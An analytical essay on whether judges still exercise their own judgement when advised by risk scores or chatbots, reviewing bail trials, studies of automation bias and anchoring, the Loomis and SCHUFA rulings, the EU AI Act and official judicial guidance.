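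The bail judge is already the arbitrator in this story, since other people have handed her their hardest disputes. With forty cases a day, she may deserve some relief, but the defendant and his mother have to live with the order, and on Susienka's view they deserve someone who will bear the moral burden of it. The judge's discomfort may also help them, because if she hates both options, she has a reason to look for another, such as releasing the man on condition that he stays with his sister in another town.

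Many bad bail decisions aren't tragic. If a man is in jail because nobody noticed that his court notice came back undelivered, the court has made a mistake and someone should answer for it. Danaher wants people to discuss openly whether a choice really is tragic before they delegate it, and a court would have to do this for each kind of case. A program with a written threshold makes the trade-off harder to ignore, which may increase the burden on whoever set it. Danaher suggests that designers could build systems that don't reveal how they weigh competing claims. This might comfort a judge, but the defendant wouldn't learn the reasons for his detention.

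### Citizens and the threat of algocracy

Danaher had earlier given one of the best-known warnings about government by machine. He uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms organise and constrain the decisions that govern people's lives. His argument in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) goes roughly like this:

1. Public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in the procedures that produce them and can understand those procedures.
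2. Relying on algorithms leaves people less room to take part and makes the procedures harder to understand.
3. So relying on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Better decisions wouldn't remove this threat, because good results aren't enough under the first premise. Even if a group of experts governed well, other citizens could still object to having no say. Danaher was pessimistic about both resisting algocracy and accommodating it. Resistance would mean giving up real benefits, and human reviewers may not be able to keep up with complex systems.

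In a later paper, which Berber summarises, Danaher feared that as machines took over people's work and choices, people would exercise so little agency that they became mainly moral patients. A moral patient is a being that others can treat rightly or wrongly. Everybody is one, but adults are normally moral agents as well. Someone who only approves a machine's recommendation still exercises some agency, but Danaher compared this to rubber-stamping.

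Citizens have less to lose at a bail hearing than this argument suggests. No jury sits, and most voters don't know what threshold their local judges use. The man and his sister can speak, and an automated order would make this pointless unless the court kept a hearing that could change the result. Still, a program might give citizens more say than they have over the Houston magistrates' habits, but only if its threshold were public, so that they could vote out the legislators who chose it. Who can see and change the rule therefore matters to citizens at least as much as whether a person or a program applies it.

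Citizens also depend on officials who are willing to object. Schmitz and Bryson draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka's study of officials who deal directly with the public. These officials' different moral outlooks correct one another and lead some of them to question instructions or expose wrongdoing. An office that replaced most of them with software would have fewer potential whistle-blowers, even if the software made no mistakes. But officials can also use this independence to obstruct a policy that voters were right to want.

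### Less evil or more agency

Suppose judges wrongly jail 40 of every 1,000 defendants and a program would wrongly jail 30. If we keep the judges to preserve human moral agency, ten more defendants in every 1,000 are wrongly jailed. Berber thinks that automated decisions may create this dilemma on a large scale, forcing us to choose between a world with less evil and one in which people remain moral agents.

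Berber compares the choice between more accurate machines and human agency to the theological problem of why a good and all-powerful God allows so much evil. One answer is that God could have prevented people from doing wrong only by denying them free will, and free will is worth the harm people do with it. Anyone who rejects more accurate machines to protect human agency is similarly judging that agency is worth the additional errors. Berber doesn't say whether this judgement is correct, and complains that we have no principled way of deciding.

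We could accept the machines, ban them or use them as advisers. Berber finds using them as advisers the most attractive option in theory, but points out that people may not understand the system's reasons, or may follow it against their own judgement to avoid blame. The best option could also differ between areas. Saving hundreds of lives might justify handing over some medical decisions, but higher profits might not justify handing over any decisions.

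The dilemma is less stark in court. The ten extra people would be detained mainly to preserve the agency of judges, since defendants don't decide their own cases anyway. Everyone would still make moral decisions elsewhere, such as whether to keep a promise, how to raise their children and how to vote. The dilemma also arises only if we can tell that the program's decisions are better, which, as the two panels showed, may itself be morally disputed.

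Berber also notes that legal systems already ask people to give up some of their moral agency. The owner of the burgled shop is not allowed to punish the burglar himself, and most people consider this an achievement of civilisation. This is a strong reply to the view that giving up a moral decision is always a loss. But the owner hands his decision to people who exercise their own judgement, and he may one day serve on a jury himself. If a program decides, nobody exercises moral judgement about the individual case. Berber adds that people who stopped acting as moral agents could change their minds and start again. That would be harder if they had lost the skill.

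### What a decisive test would measure

A good test of deskilling would randomly assign judges, both new and experienced, to three groups for about two years. One group would work as usual. Another would receive the program's advice. The third would get no advice but would have as much extra time per case as the program is meant to save, so researchers could separate the effect of time from the effect of advice. All the judges would decide mock bail hearings without help before and after this period.

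People disagree about which orders are correct, so the researchers couldn't count correct orders. They could plant facts that almost everyone considers relevant, such as a returned letter or a dependent parent, and record whether the judge noticed and asked about them. They could also check whether irrelevant details swayed her and whether she could answer a serious objection to her order. Suppose that judges with advice noticed 70 of 100 planted facts at the start and 60 at the end, while judges working as usual went from 70 to 68. The program would then account for 8 points of the 10-point fall.

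To study responsibility, researchers could give judges identical mock case files with randomly assigned recommendations from a program. If the recommendations changed the judges' orders but never appeared in their reasons, people reading those reasons couldn't see the program's influence. Other participants could rate how much blame the same judge deserved with and without the program, a comparison Lima and colleagues didn't make. For citizens, researchers could measure whether defendants and voters were able to find out what the rule was, challenge it and get it changed.

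Finally, the researchers should take the program away and keep testing the judges. If judges recovered within a few weeks, a court could deal with deskilling by making them work unaided now and then. If experienced judges recovered but those who had started with the program never caught up, the court would need to train new judges before giving them the program's advice.

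## Whether judges who receive advice still decide

A judge may still have the skill to decide a case but not use it. If the program recommends detention and she signs the order without weighing anything herself, the court's decision is automated. Supporters of decision support assume that this rarely happens. Researchers have now studied advised judges in real courts, but it is hard to tell who decided a case, because a judge whose order matches the recommendation may have followed it or reached the same view on her own.

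Judges who work without a program don't always decide independently either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), reviewing the research on judges and risk scores in *Man and Machine*, mention a 1975 study in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. A program's advice might therefore displace the prosecutor's influence as much as the judge's own judgement.

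### The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan

The largest experiment so far tested a research and drafting assistant, not a risk score. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, a paper presented at the National Bureau of Economic Research in the United States, describe a chatbot they built for Pakistan's trial courts. JudgeGPT uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models, which newer ones have since overtaken. It searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes and cites the passages it finds. The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges, about half of the country's total, to three groups:

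| Group | Judges | Training | Logins per judge, compared with control | Prompts per judge, compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT with tailored training | 1,197 | Six 90-minute lectures on using the tool in judicial work | +56 | +212 |
| JudgeGPT with generic training | 180 | A general course on technology and law | +10 | +25 |
| Control, without JudgeGPT | 182 | The same general course | | |

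Pakistan's court records count resolved cases by district, not by judge. For their main result on output, the researchers therefore compared districts rather than these groups, using the share of each district's judges who had received the tool with tailored training in early 2024. They estimate that a district with the median share, about 20%, resolved 1,848 more cases a year than it would have if none of its judges had received both. This is 6.3% of the average district's total. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%, and that decline was no longer statistically significant after the strictest corrections.

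The increase is surprisingly large. If a fifth of the judges produced all of it, and judges have similar caseloads, each of them must have resolved nearly a third more cases (6.3% divided by 20%). Yet after 40 weeks the judges with tailored training had logged in about 60 times on average, or one and a half times a week. A few sessions might have saved a lot of time, or the course might have led judges to use other chatbots. The estimate also uses only one year of records after the training began. The judges had volunteered, and the researchers were testing their own tool. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports that one of the researchers, Elliott Ash, taught the tailored course.

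A court can resolve more cases whether or not its judges still decide them, so the chat logs are more relevant to who is deciding. In nearly 60% of prompts, judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal rule. In about a fifth, the judge seemed to have already decided the outcome and wanted help wording it. In another fifth, judges asked the chatbot to assess which decision was right, supply the reasoning or write an order with little input from them.

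Each judge sent about 200 prompts in 40 weeks, so this last group comes to about 40 prompts per judge. The average judge in the sample decided 115 cases a month, or about 1,060 in 40 weeks. Even if each of the 40 prompts concerned a different case, she asked JudgeGPT for this kind of help in only about 4% of her cases. Tailored training also shifted use towards improving and summarising text, and away from open legal questions, which chatbots are more likely to answer with invented law.

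The logs don't record what judges did with the answers. If a judge asks only what "serious risk" means, her prompt counts as a request for information, but a wrong explanation may still lead her to jail a man. The logs also don't cover other chatbots, and 55% of the control judges described themselves as frequent users of generative AI.

Mehmood and colleagues also had a language model compare opinions each judge wrote before and after the training. It chose the later opinion in about 59% of comparisons for judges with tailored training and 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choices about as often as they agreed with each other, roughly 70% of the time. This is some evidence of better writing. But a judge can sign a well-written opinion that had little to do with how she reached her ruling, and the researchers had no way to check whether the rulings were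 right.

Similar tools are already common elsewhere. In a random-sample survey by Northwestern University researchers, 60% of US federal judges said they used at least one AI tool in their work, though few used one daily (The Law Reporters, *Majority of US Federal Judges Now Use Artificial Intelligence, Study Shows*, 2026).

### The Dane County trial

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, comes closer to our bail hearing. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a paper whose final version appeared in 2025, analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases. For each case, a program called the Public Safety Assessment scored the risks that the defendant would miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime, using his age and criminal history. A fixed formula turned the scores into a recommendation. The court could release the defendant on a signature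 bond, which requires no money in advance, or demand cash bail. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see the recommendation. Because the program produced one in every case, they could also check how often the judge agreed with recommendations she hadn't seen. These percentages come from the paper's case counts:

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
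|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 943 | 948 |
| Order matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the program recommended cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail when the program recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The right-hand column shows that the judge's orders matched the program's recommendations three times out of four, but she would have issued the same order in about 70% of cases anyway. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, whereas complete deference would have raised it by 30.1. The program therefore moved her about 19% of the way from her own orders to the program's. This percentage is a rough counterpart of *w*, the fraction by which an adviser pulls a judge towards its threshold.

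The advice didn't measurably improve the judge's orders. We can't know how a defendant who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, but random assignment let the researchers estimate the difference between advised and unadvised decisions. They counted an order as an error if it set cash bail for someone who would have caused no trouble on a signature bond, or gave a signature bond to someone who then caused trouble. The overall error rate was about the same with and without the recommendation. They also found no clear sign that seeing the program's recommendation helped her depart from it in the right cases.

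The program would have done worse than the judge if it had decided alone, mainly because it would have demanded cash bail needlessly. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the same information to Llama 3, an open language model now about two years old, and found that it would also have done worse. The comparison depends partly on a value judgement about how bad each kind of error is. When the researchers measured failure by new crimes, the data favoured the unaided judge over the program if a needless demand for cash was at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that led to a crime. Below that ratio the result was unclear, but the data did not favour the program at any ratio they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

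The trial took place in one county, and the analysis covers only about 40% of the enrolled cases. Some defendants pay cash bail, so imposing it doesn't always lead to jail. The same judge decided cases with and without the recommendation, so she may have learned what the program tended to recommend and allowed for it even when she couldn't see it. In that case the 5.6 points would understate the program's influence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the first randomised field trial of such scores in court, and they discuss no other in their review.

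### Automation bias, anchoring and selective override

If advice works as intended, judges should change their orders when the program knows something they don't, and the orders should get better. In Dane County some orders changed but didn't get measurably better. There are several less welcome reasons why an order might follow advice, or depart from it, and each would leave a different pattern in the data:

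| Pattern | What the judge does | How it would appear in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Follows the program without adequate checking | She follows it as readily when the file shows that it is wrong as when it is right |
| Anchoring | Starts from the program's figure and adjusts too little | She gives harsher orders on the same file when it shows a higher figure, even if chance produced the difference |
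| Selective override | Departs from the program more for some kinds of defendants | Among defendants with equal scores, departures depend on age, race or the type of charge |

Anchoring can affect experienced lawyers even when the number used as an anchor is obviously meaningless. In a German experiment published in 2006, Birte Englich and colleagues asked legal professionals to throw a pair of dice before sentencing a shoplifter in an invented case. The dice were loaded, and those who threw a high number chose longer sentences than those who threw a low one. Unlike a dice throw, a risk score contains some information about the case, so it is harder to say how much influence is too much.

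The Dane County figures look more like anchoring than automation bias. Seeing a recommendation moved the judge's orders towards it in both directions, but she still rejected about a quarter of the recommendations she saw, so she was probably not approving them all unread. In a 2019 laboratory study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, people changed their forecasts in only 7% of cases after seeing a program's advice. In another from the same year, advised participants forecast better than unadvised ones but would have done better still by deferring to the program more often, since it was more accurate alone.

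Selective override can be good. If a judge departs from the program's advice mainly when a court notice came back undelivered, she is doing what the court hoped she would. Selective override is worrying when the departures vary with the defendant's race. Researchers therefore need to know why she departed from the advice, but case records often omit her reasons.

### How many judges override well

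The best evidence on how well judges override algorithms comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, in which Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who could depart from an algorithm's recommendation. When they did so, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Most judges' overrides were no better than if they had picked the cases at random.

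The successful group was only about six of the 62 judges. To find out what they did differently, the researchers collected further details from the case reports, such as where the defendant lived and whether there were aggravating circumstances. These details helped to predict the successful judges' orders, but not the others'. The successful judges were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult. The unsuccessful ones were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although such an address did little to predict whether someone would cause trouble. Angelova and colleagues suggest that the better judges use relevant information that the algorithm lacks and react less to striking events.

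These results support part of the argument for advice, because some judges notice things that the program misses. But a court can't assume that its own judges are among them. It could tell each judge how her past overrides turned out, which bail judges rarely learn. It could also add the most useful details that judges notice to the program, although this would shrink the best judges' advantage.

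The finding seems to conflict with the result from Dane County, where the program did worse than the judge. The studies used different programs and different judges, so both results may be correct. Many of these programs are also fairly weak. One common measure is how often a program gives a higher risk score to a defendant who failed on release than to one who didn't. A coin toss would score 50% and a perfect program 100%. A systematic review covering six pretrial tools found results between 64% and 73%. A judge has good reason to override advice of that quality, but her own forecast may be no better.

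### Judges who stopped following the advice

Older evidence from two US states suggests that the influence of risk scores can fade. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the legal scholar Megan Stevenson examined records of more than a million criminal cases in Kentucky, where a 2011 law made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. She reported that judges at first changed how they set bail, but the number of people released before trial rose only slightly, and the changes wore off as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crimes by released defendants also rose. Her study compared periods before and after the law, so other changes in the state could have contributed.

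Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003 to help divert low-risk offenders from prison. Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac published an observational study of it in 2024, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise. Judges often departed from the recommendations, and the score's influence declined over time. Age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient departures, while Black defendants tended to get longer sentences than the recommendation implied. Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the program's advice on diversion. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. The simulation assumed that people sent to prison would otherwise have reoffended as often as released people with the same score, which may be wrong if the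 judges had noticed something about them that the score missed.

The wider evidence also suggests small effects. One review of 22 observational studies found modest reductions in both incarceration and reoffending after courts adopted risk assessment, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that fears of widespread automation bias among judges lack support so far. That seems fair for the tools they cover, which mostly give a judge a number or a short recommendation. It is less reassuring about language models that draft rulings, because a judge who rejects a draft has to redo most of the work, while rejecting a risk score only means writing a different order. Research outside the courts also links automation bias to workload, so a judge with forty cases may be more prone to it than the participants in an experiment.

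### How a recommendation changes the cost of a mistake

Advice can also change an order without changing what the judge believes about the defendant. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. In marginal cases, recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40%, apart from any effect of the program's forecast. Albright thinks recommendations may change the consequences of certain decisions for the judge.

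Blame is an obvious example of such a cost. If the judge releases a man who then attacks someone, his name and hers may both be in the newspaper. If she jails a man who would have come back to court, nobody will ever know. Earlier, detention had the lower expected harm when the risk *p* exceeded *D* / (*D* + *R*), where *D* is the harm of a needless detention and *R* that of a release that goes wrong. Now add *B*, the cost to the judge of the blame she expects if she releases someone who then fails. She will detain him when

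*p* > *D* / (*D* + *R* + *B*).

Suppose that *D* and *R* are both 1 and *B* is 2. Her threshold is then 25%, so she jails the man with the 30% score. But if the program recommends release, she can say that she followed the official advice, which halves the blame she expects. *B* falls to 1, her threshold rises to 33%, and she releases him, although her forecast and her view of what is right haven't changed.

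It isn't obvious whether she has more or less control over this decision than before. Without the blame, her threshold would have been 50%, so the recommendation to release brought her order closer to her own moral view. But a recommendation to detain would have the opposite effect, because releasing him against official advice would look reckless. A court might reasonably want only the first effect, and could get it by letting the program recommend release but never detention. Albright's results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, since judges may also treat a recommendation as an expert opinion or an instruction from their superiors.

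### Why both deference and override can fail

A judge who almost always follows the program can correct few of its mistakes, but constantly overriding it can also defeat the purpose of the advice. Virginia's legislature wanted to keep low-risk offenders out of prison, so the policy failed each time a judge sent one there despite the recommendation. If judges depart from the advice at random, they add errors, and the court has still paid for the program.

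The override rate alone can't distinguish good judging from bad. Suppose that 20 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and compare three judges:

| | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 0 of 20 (0%) | 0 of 80 (0%) | 0 points |
| Overrides half at random | 10 of 20 (50%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 0 points |
| Overrides with care | 10 of 20 (50%) | 4 of 80 (5%) | 45 points |

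The first judge overrides none of the program's recommendations and the second overrides 50, but neither can tell when the program is wrong. The third overrides 14, and is right about most of them. A court that set a target override rate of, say, 15% would be equally satisfied with her and with a judge who overrode 15 recommendations at random.

A judge can also make good decisions while ignoring the advice completely. She might work out for herself which defendants to release, and her orders would then depart from the program mostly where it was wrong. The last column would give her a high score, even though the program contributed nothing. The random withholding of recommendations in Dane County was useful because it showed how much the advice changed the judge's orders. A court needs to measure that as well as whether the judge can spot the program's mistakes, which the last column would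 show.

### Influence on forecasts and influence on values

Nearly all of these studies score a judge's order by whether the defendant later missed court or committed a crime. As in the New York bail simulation, a judge who knowingly accepted a risk for the sake of a defendant's mother can be marked as having made an error. Some of the unsuccessful overrides in the study by Angelova and colleagues could be deliberate choices like this. So could the lenient departures in Virginia, because a judge may think a young man deserves less punishment while accepting that he is more likely to reoffend.

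Advice can therefore influence a judge in two ways. It can change how risky she thinks the defendant is, or how much risk she is willing to accept. Suppose she begins by estimating the man's risk at 45% and would release anyone below 35%:

| | Before the advice | Advice changes her forecast | Advice changes her values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her estimate of his risk | 45% | 30% | 45% |
| The risk she will accept | 35% | 35% | 50% |
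| Her order | Detain | Release | Release |

The court's records would show the same change to the order in both cases. But someone who thinks programs should supply predictions and people should supply values will welcome the change in the judge's forecast and worry about the change in the judge's values.

A few experiments have looked for the second kind of influence. In one, reported in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked 2,140 members of the public to make simulated decisions about pretrial release or government loans. Seeing a risk assessment improved people's forecasts, but it also changed how they used those forecasts. In the bail task, participants became more sensitive to increases in the risk they perceived. In the loan task, they became more cautious and so gave less aid.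 The program included no instruction to give risk more weight. Putting a number on risk, and not on a defendant's job or family, may have been enough to make risk seem more important.

These participants weren't judges, and their decisions had no consequences for anyone. In an experiment published in 2020, Jennifer Skeem and colleagues had tested 340 real judges with an invented sentencing case. The same risk information made the judges less likely to imprison a relatively well-off defendant and more likely to imprison a poor one. One possible explanation is that judges treat poverty as a reason for sympathy when they see no risk score, but as a sign of danger when they see one. If so, the advice changed the moral significance judges gave to a fact already in the file.

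No comparable field study seems to have followed the same judges for years to see whether advice changes their values. Such a study would be hard to interpret, because values also change for good reasons, such as when a judge learns from a program how many harmless people she has been jailing.

### Measurements that would show a judge is still judging

A court could run some of the necessary tests during its ordinary work. The simplest is to withhold the program's advice in a random share of cases, perhaps one in ten, and compare the orders judges make with and without it. The test should continue for several years, because judges may follow a new program closely at first and then lose interest, as they seem to have done in Kentucky, or trust it more as they get used to it. The court should also compare each judge's orders separately, because an average effect of 19% could mean that every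 judge gives the program a little weight, or that one judge in five follows it completely and the rest ignore it.

If the court already asks the judge for a provisional order before she sees any advice, it could also ask her to estimate the defendant's risk, then ask for both again after she sees the advice. To measure her values separately, the court could occasionally give her mock cases that specify the risk, such as a man with a 30% chance of failing, and ask whether she would release him. If her answers in the mock cases shift after a year with the program, better forecasts can't explain the change.

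Researchers could also test for anchoring with the mock files that would help them study responsibility, by randomly assigning scores of 25%, 30% or 35%. A judge who trusts the program should respond a little to the difference, but she shouldn't ignore strong evidence in the file because of it. Researchers could base some scores on an obvious mistake, such as someone else's conviction, and count how often judges notice. They should also time the judges, because one who spends ten seconds on files where she agrees with the program and ten minutes on files where she doesn't may be checking only the advice she dislikes.

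No single override rate or value of *w* marks the point at which a judge stops deciding, because a judge with an excellent program ought to follow it more often than a judge with a poor one. The most direct test is to vary a morally relevant fact that the program leaves out. Researchers could give judges two versions of a file with the same score, only one of which mentions that the man is his mother's carer. Some judges will reasonably conclude that this isn't enough to release him. But if a judge never asks who would look after the mother, and gives the same order whenever the score is the same, the program is deciding her cases.

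## What laws and courts require of the human decision-maker

Current rules overwhelmingly favour programs that advise judges over programs that decide for them. A judge who signs whatever order a program recommends without reading the file therefore goes against almost all official texts, but it is harder to find a rule that someone could enforce against her. Many of the rules concern who issues an order or what reasons go with it, and a judge can sign an order and attach reasons without having judged the case.

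### What the Loomis ruling allows a score to do

The best-known ruling on judges advised by algorithms is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis's pre-sentence report included his high COMPAS scores but warned that such scores weren't meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison. The prosecutor still told the trial judge to consider them in sentencing. The judge cited them among his reasons for ruling out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five more under supervision.

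He appealed on the ground that using the scores had denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. He gave three reasons:

- **Accuracy.** COMPAS is a trade secret, so he couldn't check whether his scores were right. The court answered that he could see the scores and check the 21 questions and answers about his record, one of which said that he had 12 earlier arrests. He could therefore have corrected a wrong number of arrests, but he couldn't have argued that the program gave arrests too much weight.
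- **Individual treatment.** The scores describe groups. Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledges that a young, unemployed offender who was first arrested early and has failed under supervision will get a medium or high violence score even if he has never been violent. The court agreed that this would be a problem if the score determined the sentence, but thought that a score considered alongside other factors gave the judge more complete information.
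- **Gender.** COMPAS takes gender into account, though the two sides couldn't even agree on how, because the method is secret. The court held that this made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis hadn't shown that the judge relied on his gender.

The court upheld the sentence but restricted how judges may use the scores. A judge may consider a score when diverting a low-risk offender from prison, assessing whether someone can live safely under supervision, or setting the conditions of that supervision. She may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it can't be the determining factor in deciding whether supervision would be safe. The court's main reason was that a sentence has several purposes, including retribution and deterrence, while COMPAS only predicts reoffending and identifies treatment needs.

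These limits are hard to apply consistently. If a judge keeps one man out of prison because his score is low, she has used the score to decide whether he goes to prison. A second man with the same record of offences goes to prison because his score is too high for the same leniency.

### Warnings and independent reasons

The court also required every pre-sentence report with a COMPAS assessment to include a written warning that lists these limits and tells the judge that:

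- the firm has used trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors;
- the scores can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- it compares defendants with a national sample, nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change;
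- its makers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

A warning in the file can inform an attentive judge, but the court can't tell from its presence whether she read it. A more demanding rule requires her to explain which other factors independently support the sentence. In Loomis's case, the trial judge said at a later hearing that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted this and concluded that he had given the scores little or no weight.

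Judges probably cannot know this about themselves. The requirement of independent support also misses some kinds of influence. Suppose the other factors would justify any prison term from four to seven years, and a high score moves the judge from five years to six. She can truthfully say that the other factors support six years, though they also support five. But the score has added a year to the sentence, which is the effect on severity that the court prohibited.

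Two justices wrote separately about what judges have to do. Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it, by which she meant that they may weigh it along with other factors but not depend on it. The distinction is sensible, but a judge who relied on the score could write the same opinion as one who only considered it.

Justice Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the particular sentence. That would be harder to fake, though judges could end up pasting a standard paragraph into every opinion. She also called her own court's lack of understanding of COMPAS a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and got few answers, and the court had refused a brief that Northpointe offered. If a state's highest court couldn't find out how the program worked, a trial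 judge with forty cases is unlikely to do so.

### When the score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, an organisation cannot avoid this rule by just having an employee click "approve". The oversight must be meaningful and carried out by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

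The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) took a different approach in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a private German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked for an explanation, SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and weights as trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

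The German court handling the case found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that when a score plays such a determining role, calculating it is already a decision under Article 22. Otherwise, a credit agency and a bank could avoid the rule by dividing the work between them. The agency could say it hadn't decided anything, and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22.

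This comes closer than the Loomis ruling to testing for real judgement, because a human decision at the end isn't enough on its own. If the same principle applied to bail hearings, a court couldn't defend its program by pointing to the judge's signature on every order. It would have to consider how strongly judges drew on the scores in practice.

But a program's influence is hard to measure from the orders alone, because judges may agree with a program without being influenced by it, as the Dane County judge often did. The CJEU relied on the German court's finding about banks, so it didn't have to separate influence from agreement or say exactly how strong the influence has to be.

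Article 22 also makes exceptions for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a national or EU law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person explicitly consents. The safeguards must at least let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. A legislature could therefore authorise a program to decide some cases and let people bring the result to a human afterwards. This would not satisfy someone who thinks, like Susienka, that a person is owed a human judgement in the first place.

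The GDPR wouldn't normally apply to the man at our bail hearing, because a separate EU directive covers the use of personal data by criminal justice authorities. The directive has a similar rule against solely automated decisions, again with an exception for decisions authorised by law. A court might extend the reasoning in SCHUFA to that rule, but a judge's position differs somewhat from a bank's, because she has to hear the defendant and give reasons, and he can usually appeal.

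A later case dealt with the secrecy that had troubled Loomis. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts how a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025, the CJEU held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the authority or court, which then balances the competing interests. Loomis had no comparable way to get the weights behind his scores examined.

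### The EU's rules for AI in courts

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. It treats similar systems in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, the same way. It excludes software that only does administrative work, such as removing names from judgments, from this category.

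Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. The organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These rules could rule out some sham arrangements. A court would have trouble complying if its judges had no training on the program or no power to depart from its recommendations. But the duties mainly concern what the judge is able to do. The system could still comply with Article 14 if a judge with the training, the time and an override button signed every recommendation unread, because its design allowed her to oversee it.

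The Act's clearest statement about judges is in recital 61, part of the explanatory text before the binding articles. It allows AI to support judges' decision-making but not replace it, and adds that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital doesn't create an enforceable right by itself. The phrase "human-driven" is also vague. It clearly covers a judge who forms her own view before seeing the program's advice, but it is less clear whether it covers one who reads a finished draft and finds nothing to change.

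The EU has also postponed the main duties for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, a European court's obligations when using a program come mainly from data protection law, national procedure and the right to a fair trial.

### Official guidance for judges

The judiciary of England and Wales published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* in October 2026. It calls its approach "cautious but positive" and intends to adopt AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making", with strict safeguards and robust testing. The statement guides senior judges and officials on matters such as pilots, training and governance. It complements the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which is for individual judges and makes them personally responsible for material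 produced in their name.

Personal responsibility gives a judge a strong reason to check what she signs. But it only determines who answers for a mistake. It doesn't establish whether she used her judgement, and it may have little effect when nobody notices the mistake. The position statement could have more effect if the promised testing covers judges as well as software, because a pilot could find that a program summarises files accurately without finding out whether judges stop reading them.

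UNESCO's guidelines for courts, published in December 2025, also treat AI as a way to assist judges, not replace them. Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, has defended people's access to a human judge. Courts could provide this access by having a human decide every case, or by letting a program decide first and giving anyone who objects a full hearing before a human judge. The second approach would save more time, but a defendant might have to wait in jail for the hearing, and someone without a lawyer might not know to ask for one.

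China's Supreme People's Court said in a December 2022 opinion that AI may not decide cases in place of judges, however advanced the technology becomes. Judges may use its output only for reference, and they remain responsible for their decisions. This is one of the firmest official statements on the question. Better machines wouldn't lift the ban, so it is closer to Weizenbaum's "always and necessarily" than to his "now".

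However, even such a firm rule can leave the judge under pressure. Some Chinese courts have used software that warns when a draft judgment differs too much from decisions in similar cases. The judge can ignore the warning, but if her superiors also see it and expect an explanation, following the usual pattern will be easier than departing from it.

According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026), a US federal trial judge told the *Wall Street Journal* how he had used AI to help with an election law case. In a February 2026 ruling on an appeal that may or may not have involved the same case, the Fifth Circuit appeals court repeated Senator Grassley's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment" and expressed concern that the public might think judges were outsourcing their work.

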